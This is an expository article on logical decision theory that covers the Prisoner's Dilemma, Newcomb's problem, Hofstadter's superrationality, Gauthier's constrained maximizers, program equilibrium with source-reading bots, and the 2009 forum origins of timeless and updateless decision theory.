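# Cooperation and fairness in logical decision theory: how agents should decide when others can predict or copy them

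## The problem: choosing when others can predict or copy your choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure of their outcomes. Game theory studies situations where several agents' results depend on one another's choices. The standard methods in both fields assume that an agent can guess at other people's decisions but that its own choice doesn't affect them. This assumption is harmless in most situations, but it becomes contentious when someone can predict the agent's choice, or when the other party uses the same reasoning and will therefore reach the same conclusion.

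Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that address these cases. Its developers worked out much of it in forum posts and mailing-list threads, starting in about 2009, and wrote papers only later. They want an agent that cooperates with others like itself, divides gains fairly with agents unlike itself, and gives no one a reason to exploit it. Most of the argument relies on a few small puzzles that require only arithmetic.

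### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a simple game a hundred times. Albert Tucker supplied the story that made the game famous, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is called cooperating, meaning with the other suspect, and confessing is called defecting.

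Any numbers in the right order will do for the payoffs. The usual ones are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where more is better and Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the table reflect everything a player cares about, including any sympathy for the other suspect. The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. They choose without seeing each other's move and cannot sign a contract.

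If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. To use this argument, the players need to know only their own payoffs and nothing about how the other one thinks.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, and it gives each player 1. A player who switches from it to cooperation drops to 0. If both players cooperate, either can gain by defecting, which raises their payoff from 3 to 5. If only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

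The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes in which no player can do better unless another does worse. Mutual defection is the only outcome off the frontier. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1, but neither will switch to cooperating alone, because that would reduce their own payoff from 1 to 0. The frontier includes the outcome where Row gets 5 and Column gets nothing, since an outcome can be on it however unequally the gains are divided. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the 5 is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, because it gives each of them only 2.5 on average.

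People do cooperate in situations that look like this. The common explanation is that the situations repeat, so someone who defects today may face retaliation tomorrow. John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that the players' failure to defect in every one of a hundred linked rounds did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. Some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give nuclear war as their example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. The hard question is whether anything can justify cooperation in a single round.

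### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

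| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Participants disagree about what that probability means.

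Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent asks how likely each outcome is given that it acts this way, and picks the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, run the calculation with a predictor of 99% accuracy:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

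So an EDT agent takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because the same formula favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the agent's choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. A competent predictor predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

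The case for CDT rests on the difference between causing a good result and producing evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but it doesn't affect the next toss. Likewise, turning down $1,000 is evidence that the box is full but doesn't cause it to be full.

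The obvious objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent with the opaque box in front of her would still have been $1,000 better off taking both. They can grant that a sensible person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is a mistake. This position is consistent but uncomfortable. As Yudkowsky and Soares stress, a CDT agent who could bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction would do so, which means CDT recommends committing in advance to go against its own later advice.

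### Playing against a copy

Newcomb's predictor sounds far-fetched, but the philosopher David Lewis found the same problem inside the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1979. If the two prisoners think exactly alike and both know it, each can treat the other's move as a very good prediction of their own. With payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, the Dilemma has the same table as Newcomb's problem, with "cooperate" in place of "take one box". Some philosophers still hold that the two puzzles differ in important ways, but the arguments for and against taking one box apply almost word for word to cooperating.

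An EDT agent facing an exact copy expects the copy to make the same move it does. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it expects 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The copy does not have to be exact. If it matches the agent's move with probability *q*, whether the agent cooperates or defects, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when *q* is above 5/7, about 71%.

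The CDT agent instead starts from a fixed probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Defecting is worth at least 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way and defects too, so each gets 1, whereas two EDT agents would each have got 3.

Software routinely interacts with exact copies of itself, which few people ever do. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that different people may each use a copy or near-copy of the same program to act for them, and these programs may then have to deal with one another.

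An LDT agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, given that anyone who runs or accurately predicts that procedure will get the same output. Against an exact copy, it therefore compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, it compares taking one box that is probably full with taking the same box, probably empty, plus $1,000, and it leaves the $1,000.

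EDT gives the same two answers, but it can go wrong when a correlation has no prediction behind it. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for some pleasant habit, and the habit itself is harmless. Taking up the habit is evidence of having the gene, so a simple EDT agent abstains, giving up the pleasure without becoming any healthier. The gene does not model anyone's reasoning, so an LDT agent sees no link between its decision and the disease and enjoys the habit, as a CDT agent would.

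Exact copies are the easiest case, but two programs with quite different code might still be able to read each other before they move. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that defection is dominant when players cannot read each other, but a program that can read its opponent can make its move depend on what it finds. Defecting may then lead the opponent to defect when cooperating would have avoided this, so comparing payoffs column by column no longer shows which move is better.

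### Wanting a deal, but not the same deal

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, only one agreement is worth having, but most dealings allow many. The Ultimatum Game is the simplest example. An experimenter provides $10 for two people who will play once. The Proposer makes a single offer of how to split the money, which the Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder accepts, both collect their shares; otherwise, both get nothing.

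A CDT Responder who sees an offer of $1 compares $1 with nothing and accepts. An EDT Responder also accepts, because once it has seen the offer, refusing gives it no evidence about the offer's size. If offers must be in whole dollars, a Proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $9. An LDT Responder also considers that the Proposer may have chosen the offer by predicting the reply.

The concepts used to analyze the Dilemma give little help in choosing a split here. Every accepted split, whether $9 and $1 or $5 each, is on the Pareto frontier, because giving one player another dollar takes it from the other. There are almost as many Nash equilibria when the Responder chooses a policy, which assigns a reply to every possible offer. If the policy is to refuse anything below $7, the Proposer does best by offering $7, and given that offer the Responder gains nothing by changing the policy.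 The same is true for every whole-dollar minimum from $1 to $9. Both players want to avoid the fallback outcome, the result if they fail to agree, which here is nothing for either.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) distinguishes the problem of agreeing on a treaty from the problem of enforcing it. He describes a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. The enforcement problem resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side may gain in the short run by cheating. States that want to limit arms face both problems, since they must choose among many possible treaties and then enforce the one they sign. In Fearon's model, making one problem easier can make the other harder. When states expect to deal with each other for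 a long time, retaliation deters cheating better, but the terms will also bind for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for good ones.

The same gap exists between programs that can enforce any agreement. They can avoid mutual defection but still disagree over the terms. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, imagines two agents who know each other's source code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. His version pays 2 for mutual defection, but the point also holds with the payoff of 1 used here. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 12. If both defect throughout, each gets 4. Now one agent announces that it will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided the other cooperates in all four. The first agent would then get 14 and the second 9. This outcome is also on the Pareto frontier,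 and 9 is much better than 4. Yudkowsky thinks the second agent should obviously refuse, because anyone who could read in its code that it accepts such deals would never offer it a better one.

A quarrel of this kind can leave both sides with nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player acts out the equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. In the Ultimatum Game, this happens when the Proposer offers $4 and the Responder insists on $6. How often real conflicts look like this is a matter of judgement, but Abram Demski claims in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) that it is the normal case. A Stag Hunt is a game in which mutual cooperation is itself an equilibrium, as with two hunters who can bring down a stag only together and would each do worse by going off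 after a hare. In Demski's view, most apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are really Stag Hunts, and the difficulty in practice is settling on one of several good outcomes that the parties rank differently.

### Three meanings of "fair"

Writers on these questions use the word "fair" for a property of problems, of players and of divisions, often without saying which they mean.

A decision problem is fair when the payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares use this definition to choose the problems on which they compare their theory with its rivals. A problem is unfair, for example, if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else, or pays people for what they would do in a different problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. Defenders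 of CDT have long argued that it is rigged against rational agents. The definition is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede a difficulty with it. If someone keeps a copy of a particular agent and fines everyone who acts as the copy does, the fine depends only on behaviour, but that agent can never avoid it, while other kinds of agents may.

A player is fair if it cooperates whenever the other player does. The best-known example is FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) also defines a program as unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. Fairness here means reciprocity between two moves, "cooperate" and "defect", and doesn't determine whether $6 and $4 is a proper way to share $10.

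The Ultimatum Game is a fair problem in the sense that the Responder's money depends only on which offers it would accept, yet it can end in a $9 to $1 split that few people would call fair. An equal split seems natural only because dollars give both players a common unit, which utilities don't. Doubling all of one player's utilities changes none of that player's choices, but it does change which outcomes look equal. In his post, Yudkowsky assumes some rule that picks out the fair result, without deriving it, and asks how an agent should treat others whose rule picks out a different one. The division an agent regards as fair is its fair point. Two honest agents can have different fair points, and each will then see the other's sincere proposal as an attempt to take too much. A bargainer is unexploitable if the other side can never gain by pushing it below its own fair point, which is a different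 requirement from the one Barasz and colleagues place on programs.

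## Cooperation from symmetry and from matching source code, 1979 to 2008

By 2008 there were two separate arguments for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Philosophers and one magazine columnist argued from the similarity between the players. Game theorists replaced the players with computer programs that could read each other's source code, and proved theorems about them. Meanwhile, members of a small mailing list were asking what a person should do when their copies face the same choice.

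### The other prisoner as a predictor

Steven Brams, in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), had already described the Dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the argument its standard form. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the thousand behind. From one prisoner's side, the situation is this:

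1. He can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. Nothing he does now affects whether he gets the million.
3. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions, but there the million depends on a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis removes the features of the prediction that don't affect the decision. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, because all that matters is that the agent can't influence it. Nobody even has to make it, as long as the million depends on some process that could have supported a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in the same situation and seeing what it does. The other prisoner is also a replica of sorts, though usually a poor one, and putting him in the predictor's role turns Newcomb's problem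 into the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A poor replica is good enough, because an EDT agent leaves the thousand whenever it thinks the replica's average reliability is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here that threshold is 50.05%, which is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is about 71%, and two strangers might well fall short of it. Lewis accepts that below the threshold every theory recommends defecting. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems.

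The equivalence doesn't settle which choice is right. Lewis sided with CDT and would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis's points supported the opposite conclusion. Leslie imagined an exact double of himself in another half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. Leslie's throw doesn't cause the double's throw, but it does guarantee it. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as causing for getting things done.

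### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a June 1983 *Scientific American* column in which he tested a similar argument. He had written to twenty friends, offering them money from the magazine and asking each to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) without consulting anyone. He matched each answer against the other nineteen, using the usual payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

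He hoped that his friends would reason as follows:

1. All the players face the same problem and decide by reasoning alone.
2. A valid argument compels every rational thinker, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39.
3. So if reasoning settles the matter, either all the players cooperate or all of them defect.
4. Each player gets $57 in the first case and $19 in the second.
5. Each player prefers $57, so reasoning recommends cooperation.

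Hofstadter called players who think this way superrational. They must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the core of the argument back to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966 without pressing it very hard.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector collected $43, with $5 for each of the six cooperators and $1 for each of the other thirteen defectors. Each cooperator collected $15. Even the cooperators dismayed Hofstadter, because he thought they had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it, another friend didn't want to appear in print as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. The contest is thus poor evidence of how superrational players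 would do, because hardly any of these players were superrational. Hofstadter's letter had told them they were all about equally bright, but he later wished he had stressed their rationality too.

A game theorist can accept the step from "we reason alike" to "so we choose alike" and still hold that rational players defect. Because defection dominates, they all reach the conclusion that they should defect, and they get $19 each. The case for cooperation comes from steps 4 and 5, where a player treats "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects" as her two options. An EDT agent can reason this way and a CDT agent can't, for the same reasons as when they play against a copy.

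Hofstadter answered the charge that this is magical thinking with an example from arithmetic. Suppose you and several other people are each dividing 507 by 13. You write 49, then notice the slip and change it to 39. The answers in the others' sealed envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39 too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the argument needs telepathy. But a causal decision theorist would describe the envelopes the same way and conclude that a player's choice affects only what that player expects of the others. So the argument won't convince anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

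Step 3 also depends on a condition for which Hofstadter had no proof, that a uniquely rational answer exists. The mathematician Bob Wolf told Hofstadter that the Dilemma was a paradox with no rational solution, and that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter reasonably objected that defecting did not follow from the lack of a rational solution.

Another friend, Scott Buresh, defected even though he accepted that the others thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven players would cooperate, and calculated that his best reply was to defect. Hofstadter thought Buresh was wrong to treat his mood as typical but not his calculation, because if the others were like him, they would make the same calculation and defect too.

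Real groups are mixed, so a player's best choice depends on how many of the others reason as she does. Suppose that *k* of the other nineteen will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, and that *c* of the rest will cooperate regardless. She gets 3(*k* + *c*) by cooperating and 19 + 4*c* by defecting. If nobody cooperates regardless, at least seven others must reason as she does for cooperating to be better. If six others cooperate regardless, she needs at least nine. In a group like Hofstadter's friends, with hardly any superrational players, even a superrational player would have done better by defecting.

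Players who reason alike don't always have to act alike. Hofstadter also imagined a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people if that person is the only one to send in their name. Nobody wins if they all act alike. The best shared plan is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send in their name only on one particular number. The players then follow the same policy but usually don't all act alike, and each has a just under 2% chance of winning.

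Superrational cooperation can also fail when players doubt one another. In a game that Wolf invented, each of twenty players can push a button to get $100. If nobody pushes, each gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, until he considered how doubt could spread. A player who suspects that one person might waver begins to waver too, and then realizes that everyone else is probably wavering for the same reason. If each of the other nineteen has only a 12% chance of pushing, independently of the rest, refraining is worth about $88 on average, less than the certain $100 from pushing.

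### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted an argument for cooperation between people who are not alike. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her given what others do, and so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. She also rejects terms that fall well short of a fair division.

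If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers get 3 from one another, while straightforward maximizers get 1 from everybody. A person who could choose her disposition by its payoff would then choose to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier admits that people are not transparent and assumes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

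His calculation is easy to redo with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Two of them recognize each other with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. With probability *q*, a constrained maximizer wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who recognizes her and defects. On average:

- A constrained maximizer gets 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
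- A straightforward maximizer gets 1 + 4*rq*.

Constraint is advantageous when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/2*r*. If half the population is constrained, mutual recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as misplaced trust. If only a tenth is constrained, it must be more than 6.5 times as likely. Constraint is therefore advantageous only among people who are already fairly cooperative and fairly good judges of character.

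Many critics accept this but deny that it makes the cooperative act rational, because defecting still yields a higher payoff once the other player has decided to cooperate. Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. Defenders of CDT reject the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

Gauthier's definition also doesn't settle what two constrained maximizers will do when they meet. Each cooperates if she expects the other to. They could both expect cooperation and cooperate, or both expect defection and defect, and their expectations would be correct either way. The definition is incomplete without a way for each to check whether the other will cooperate.

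### Programs that read each other

Computer programs offer one way to check it. The economist Ken Binmore suggested studying players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a program's full text, so each player could read exactly how the other decides. Binmore still thought that cooperation in the Dilemma was irrational. The economist R. P. McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard independently found the same cooperative program. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), McAfee specified it as a formula in the theory of computation, while Howard wrote it in BASIC.

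The obvious program would simulate its opponent and then respond to the result. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes. Howard avoided this by comparing texts instead of predicting moves. He called his program MIRROR, and LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
Read the opponent's source code.
If it is identical to this program's source code, cooperate.
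Otherwise, defect.
```

A program can't store a complete copy of itself to compare with its opponent's text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Howard's solution is a program that consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes is identical to the program.

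Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) generalized the idea. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz presents this as a rigorous way to carry out promises such as "I will cooperate if you will".

Here is how CliqueBot does against DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates:

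| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot detects the difference and defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can get the tempting payoff of 5 by switching, so two CliqueBots form an equilibrium.

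Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, because nothing gets more than 1 against a DefectBot. So reading source code makes cooperation stable but doesn't ensure that the players reach it. Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of his program, MIRROR, and five unconditional defectors all play one another, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each copy of MIRROR scores 13, compared with 9 for each defector.

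Howard argued that programs could compare just the subroutines they use for the Dilemma and differ in every other respect, in reply to the possible objection that a program playing its own copy is only playing itself. He also described a fast program that works out what a slower opponent will do and then makes the same move. The slower program faces Newcomb's problem, with the fast one as the predictor, and does best by cooperating.

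### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved that the same trick works in every finite game, with any number of players. His theorem uses a player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1, because the other player can defect and the best response is to defect too. Tennenholtz showed that a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by each choosing an action, possibly at random, and it gives every player at least their threat point.

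To prove it, he has all the players submit the same program, which lists an action and a punishment for each player. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it takes its player's listed action. If one player has submitted a different program, the other programs carry out the punishment for that player, who gets no more than the threat point and so gains nothing by switching.

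Game theorists already had "folk theorems" of this kind for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in the rounds that follow. Tennenholtz's version needs only one round, because the programs detect a deviation before anyone acts.

The theorem allows very unequal outcomes. Suppose that Column always cooperates and that Row cooperates with probability 1/3. Row gets 4⅓ on average and Column gets 1, the same as from mutual defection. This is a program equilibrium, and so are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and everything between the two. The theorem doesn't identify a fair division, because it rules out only outcomes that push a player below the threat point. It also leaves out some outcomes that people would find natural, because Tennenholtz's programs randomize separately. For example, two players who want to meet but prefer different places can't toss a shared coin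 to choose one.

### One changed character

The proofs assume that the players have somehow submitted identical text. If two programmers both write CliqueBot but one types an extra space, the programs don't match, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Rewording the program without changing its logic has the same effect. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".

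Either programmer could fix this by copying the other's version exactly. But if both do so at once, they swap programs, and the programs still don't match. They need to agree on a text beforehand, which may be impossible if they work at different times or don't know of each other.

Howard recognized the problem, noting that adding a few spaces to his listing would produce a new type that cooperates only with its own kind. He remarked that such hostility over tiny differences is "scarcely unknown in the real world". The economist Mikio Nakayama later generalized Howard's program to also recognize similar "kin" programs. Another solution is to give each program a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire and colleagues call this brittle because someone must still decide in advance which programs belong on the list. They wanted a program that could determine for itself which others to cooperate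 with, and their first answer was the proof-seeking FairBot.

### Copies, reruns and choices that cause nothing

The mailing-list writers instead came to the subject through the idea that all possible universes exist. In January 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai announced a list for discussing this idea. If it is true, many copies of any observer also exist. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, asked how to count these copies, for example when two computers run the same AI program on the same inputs.

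By 2002, the question had become how copies should choose. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, criticized the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. In his example, four copies of a person must each guess the millionth binary digit of pi. Two see the correct digit and two see the wrong one, and none knows whether his digit is correct. If all four guess the digit they see, the two who see the correct one are right, and one gets a very pleasant experience and the other a slightly less pleasant one. If all four guess the opposite digit, the other two are right, and both get the same very pleasant experience. A copy who reasons as if he were a random one of the four must prefer the second plan, but a person might reasonably prefer two different experiences to the same one twice. Dai therefore proposed that each copy should consider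 himself to be all four "simultaneously" and compare the complete results of the two plans.

He withdrew the proposal a month later. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) described an "Amnesiac" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players have forgotten which of the two they are. A player who considers herself to be both will cooperate. Dai found this result unintuitive and pointed out that forgetting doesn't make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium.

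The cryptographer Hal Finney disagreed. In his first reply, on 16 July 2002, he connected the case to Hofstadter and to the dispute between EDT and CDT, and asked whether a person about to be copied should resolve beforehand to cooperate. Dai thought that such a commitment would be rational. The next day, Finney argued that the usual table of four outcomes is misleading if both players run the same deterministic program. Two of the outcomes can't happen, because the other player, like an image in a mirror, must make the same choice. Of the two that remain, mutual cooperation is better. This argument goes beyond Hofstadter's appeal to shared rationality, because identical programs with identical inputs must give identical outputs, but it doesn't cover players who are only similar.

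Finney then applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor runs a deterministic subject until it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes accordingly and runs it again. The subject can't tell which run it is in, so there is a 50% chance that it is in the first, where its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Finney suggested that this might justify taking one box even on causal grounds. The suggestion works only if the subject in the first run cares what the second run receives, and if the predictor actually runs the subject instead of working out its choice by studying its code.

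Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described an ideal decision procedure in five steps. The agent identifies the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, finds the larger structures that contain it, and decides which of them it cares about. It then deduces what would follow in each of those structures from each of its options, and takes the option whose consequences it likes best. These consequences are logical as well as causal, so they include whatever copies of the agent do. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called this message a "proto-UDT", an early form of his updateless decision theory. According to the same timeline, he considered Finney's 2002 ideas close to some of those behind timeless decision theory.

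A reader objected that Dai's agent seemed to stand outside the mathematics while choosing, and asked why an agent that is itself a mathematical structure doesn't just deduce what it will do. Dai answered that no method for predicting one's own decisions can exist, because someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite. This shows only that no method works for every possible agent, since an agent that isn't built to defy the prediction might predict itself correctly. Dai's answer also leaves a difficulty in the fourth step, because the agent will take only one option and must deduce what follows from taking each of the others, even though it is mathematically false that it takes them.

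The AI researcher Gary Drescher approached the same difficulty in his book *Good and Real*, published that May. He starts from a deterministic universe and treats choosing as a process in which a machine considers its possible actions, works out what would be true if it took each one, and acts on the result. The choice matters even though the outcome was always going to happen, because the outcome comes about through that process. Drescher argues that what would be true can include things the action doesn't cause. An agent can therefore act for the sake of a full box in Newcomb's problem, or of the other player's cooperation in the Dilemma. He even recommends taking only one box when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Unlike a simple EDT agent, Drescher's doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act, but he gives no general algorithm for deciding which ones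 should count.

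## Timeless and updateless decision theory on the forums, 2009 to 2011

Drescher had no general rule for deciding which correlations an agent should act on. In August 2009, members of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, published two proposals for such a rule. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had often mentioned an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT) that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He was saving the details for a possible PhD thesis and used the puzzle to test would-be AI researchers. Wei Dai got tired of waiting and posted his own theory. Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding the key idea and soon published a summary of TDT.

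Both men treated a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places. They differed on how to work out the consequences of that output, and on whether the agent should first update its beliefs on what it has seen. They published designs, examples and arguments, but no theorems about when agents cooperate.

### A node for the computation

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely but haven't done the multiplication. If someone tells you that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the one on Venus to show the same, although no signal has passed between them.

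The causal graphs developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl have trouble with this case. A causal graph has a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Two effects of one cause are correlated, but once you know all about the cause, learning about one effect tells you nothing more about the other. You already know the full state of both calculators, so the graph implies that their displays should be independent. Yudkowsky (2010) shows the error with an example in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose all you know about 678 × 987 is that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider both equally likely. If the displays were independent, there would be a 50% chance that they disagreed, but nobody would bet on the calculators giving different answers.

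Yudkowsky's solution is to add a node for the unknown result of the computation, with an arrow to each device that carries it out. The node represents a person's uncertainty about arithmetic, not a physical cause, but this uncertainty follows the same rules as uncertainty about an unseen cause.

He then treats the agent's own decision as the result of such a computation. The graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy looks like this:

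```
        output of the shared computation
              |                  |
              v                  v
        agent's move        copy's move
              |                  |
              +--------+---------+
                       v
                agent's payoff
```

In Pearl's method, you find out what would happen if a node had a certain value by "surgery". You cut the arrows that lead into the node, give it the value, and work out the effects further down. A CDT agent operates on the node for its own move, which leaves the copy's move as it was, so defection looks better. A TDT agent operates on the top node:

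1. It sets the output to "cooperate". Both moves become cooperation, and it gets 3.
2. It sets the output to "defect". Both moves become defection, and it gets 1.
3. It returns the better output, which is "cooperate".

The copy goes through the same steps and cooperates too. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. In general, the agent picks the output *A* with the highest value of

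Σ *U*(*O*) × P(this computation outputs *A* □→ *O*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *O*, *U*(*O*) is the utility of an outcome, and the symbol □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be". The probability comes from surgery on the node for the computation.

The same rule handles the case of a gene that causes both a disease and a taste for a harmless habit. The gene may affect which computation a person's brain carries out, but no arrow leads from that computation's output back to the gene. Surgery on the output leaves the chance of having the gene unchanged, so the agent enjoys the habit.

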